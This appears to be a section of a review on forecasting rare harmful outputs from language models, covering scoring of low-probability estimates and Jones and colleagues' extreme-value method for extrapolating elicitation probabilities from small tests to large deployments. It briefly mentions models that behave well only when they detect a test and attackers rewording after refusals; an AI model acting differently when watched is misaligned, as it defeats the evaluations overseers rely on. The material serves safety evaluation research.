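This score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The method that combines records beat Parulekar and Liu's on it because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's method generally did better when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably prefer overestimates, but someone with many possible faults to investigate would waste a lot of time on them.

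Wu and Hilton suggest that such methods could eventually help with models that behave well only when they detect a test. Researchers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe across it. They would need a very strict definition of catastrophe so that harmless accidents on strange inputs didn't count. So far, the methods have worked only for single tokens in models with up to four layers, which is far short of what this would require.

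### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer who has seen no failures in a few hundred test requests may want to know what will happen with a hundred thousand. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start with each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when no failure has occurred, this probability can distinguish a request with a one-in-a-million chance of failure from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

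The highest probability will usually be larger in a larger set of requests. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to grow in a regular way. If *p* is the level that one request in *n* reaches, they define a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For large *n*, the theory of extreme values suggests a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger *n*.

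For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third each time *n* grows tenfold. One request in 10,000 should therefore reach 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or about 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 should reach 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or about 1.7 per cent. A developer could see that failures were likely before any request had produced one.

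Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information, mostly by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The method underestimated the probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

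They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is very risky. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 per cent.

The developer never sees the failures this method predicts, so the evidence for them is indirect. The method's main assumption is that requests in use will come from the same distribution as those in the test. If users start working in a new field, or attackers change their wording after each refusal, the line may no longer apply. With only ten points, one unusual request can also change the slope. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, so applying them to billions of uses assumes that the line continues well beyond the range anyone has checked.

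Angell and colleagues later used their estimates to make similar forecasts, with good results. They put 30 per cent of their reworded requests in the test and tried to predict the highest risks among the other 70 per cent. This was much easier than predicting what new users would ask, because both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests and the second was little more than twice the size of the first.

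Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. If the highest elicitation probability starts to rise, the developer may be able to act before a failure occurs. Measuring real requests also reduces the risk that the test stops resembling actual use. But the developer has to specify the unwanted behaviour in advance, so a kind of harmful answer that nobody had thought to measure would not raise this probability.
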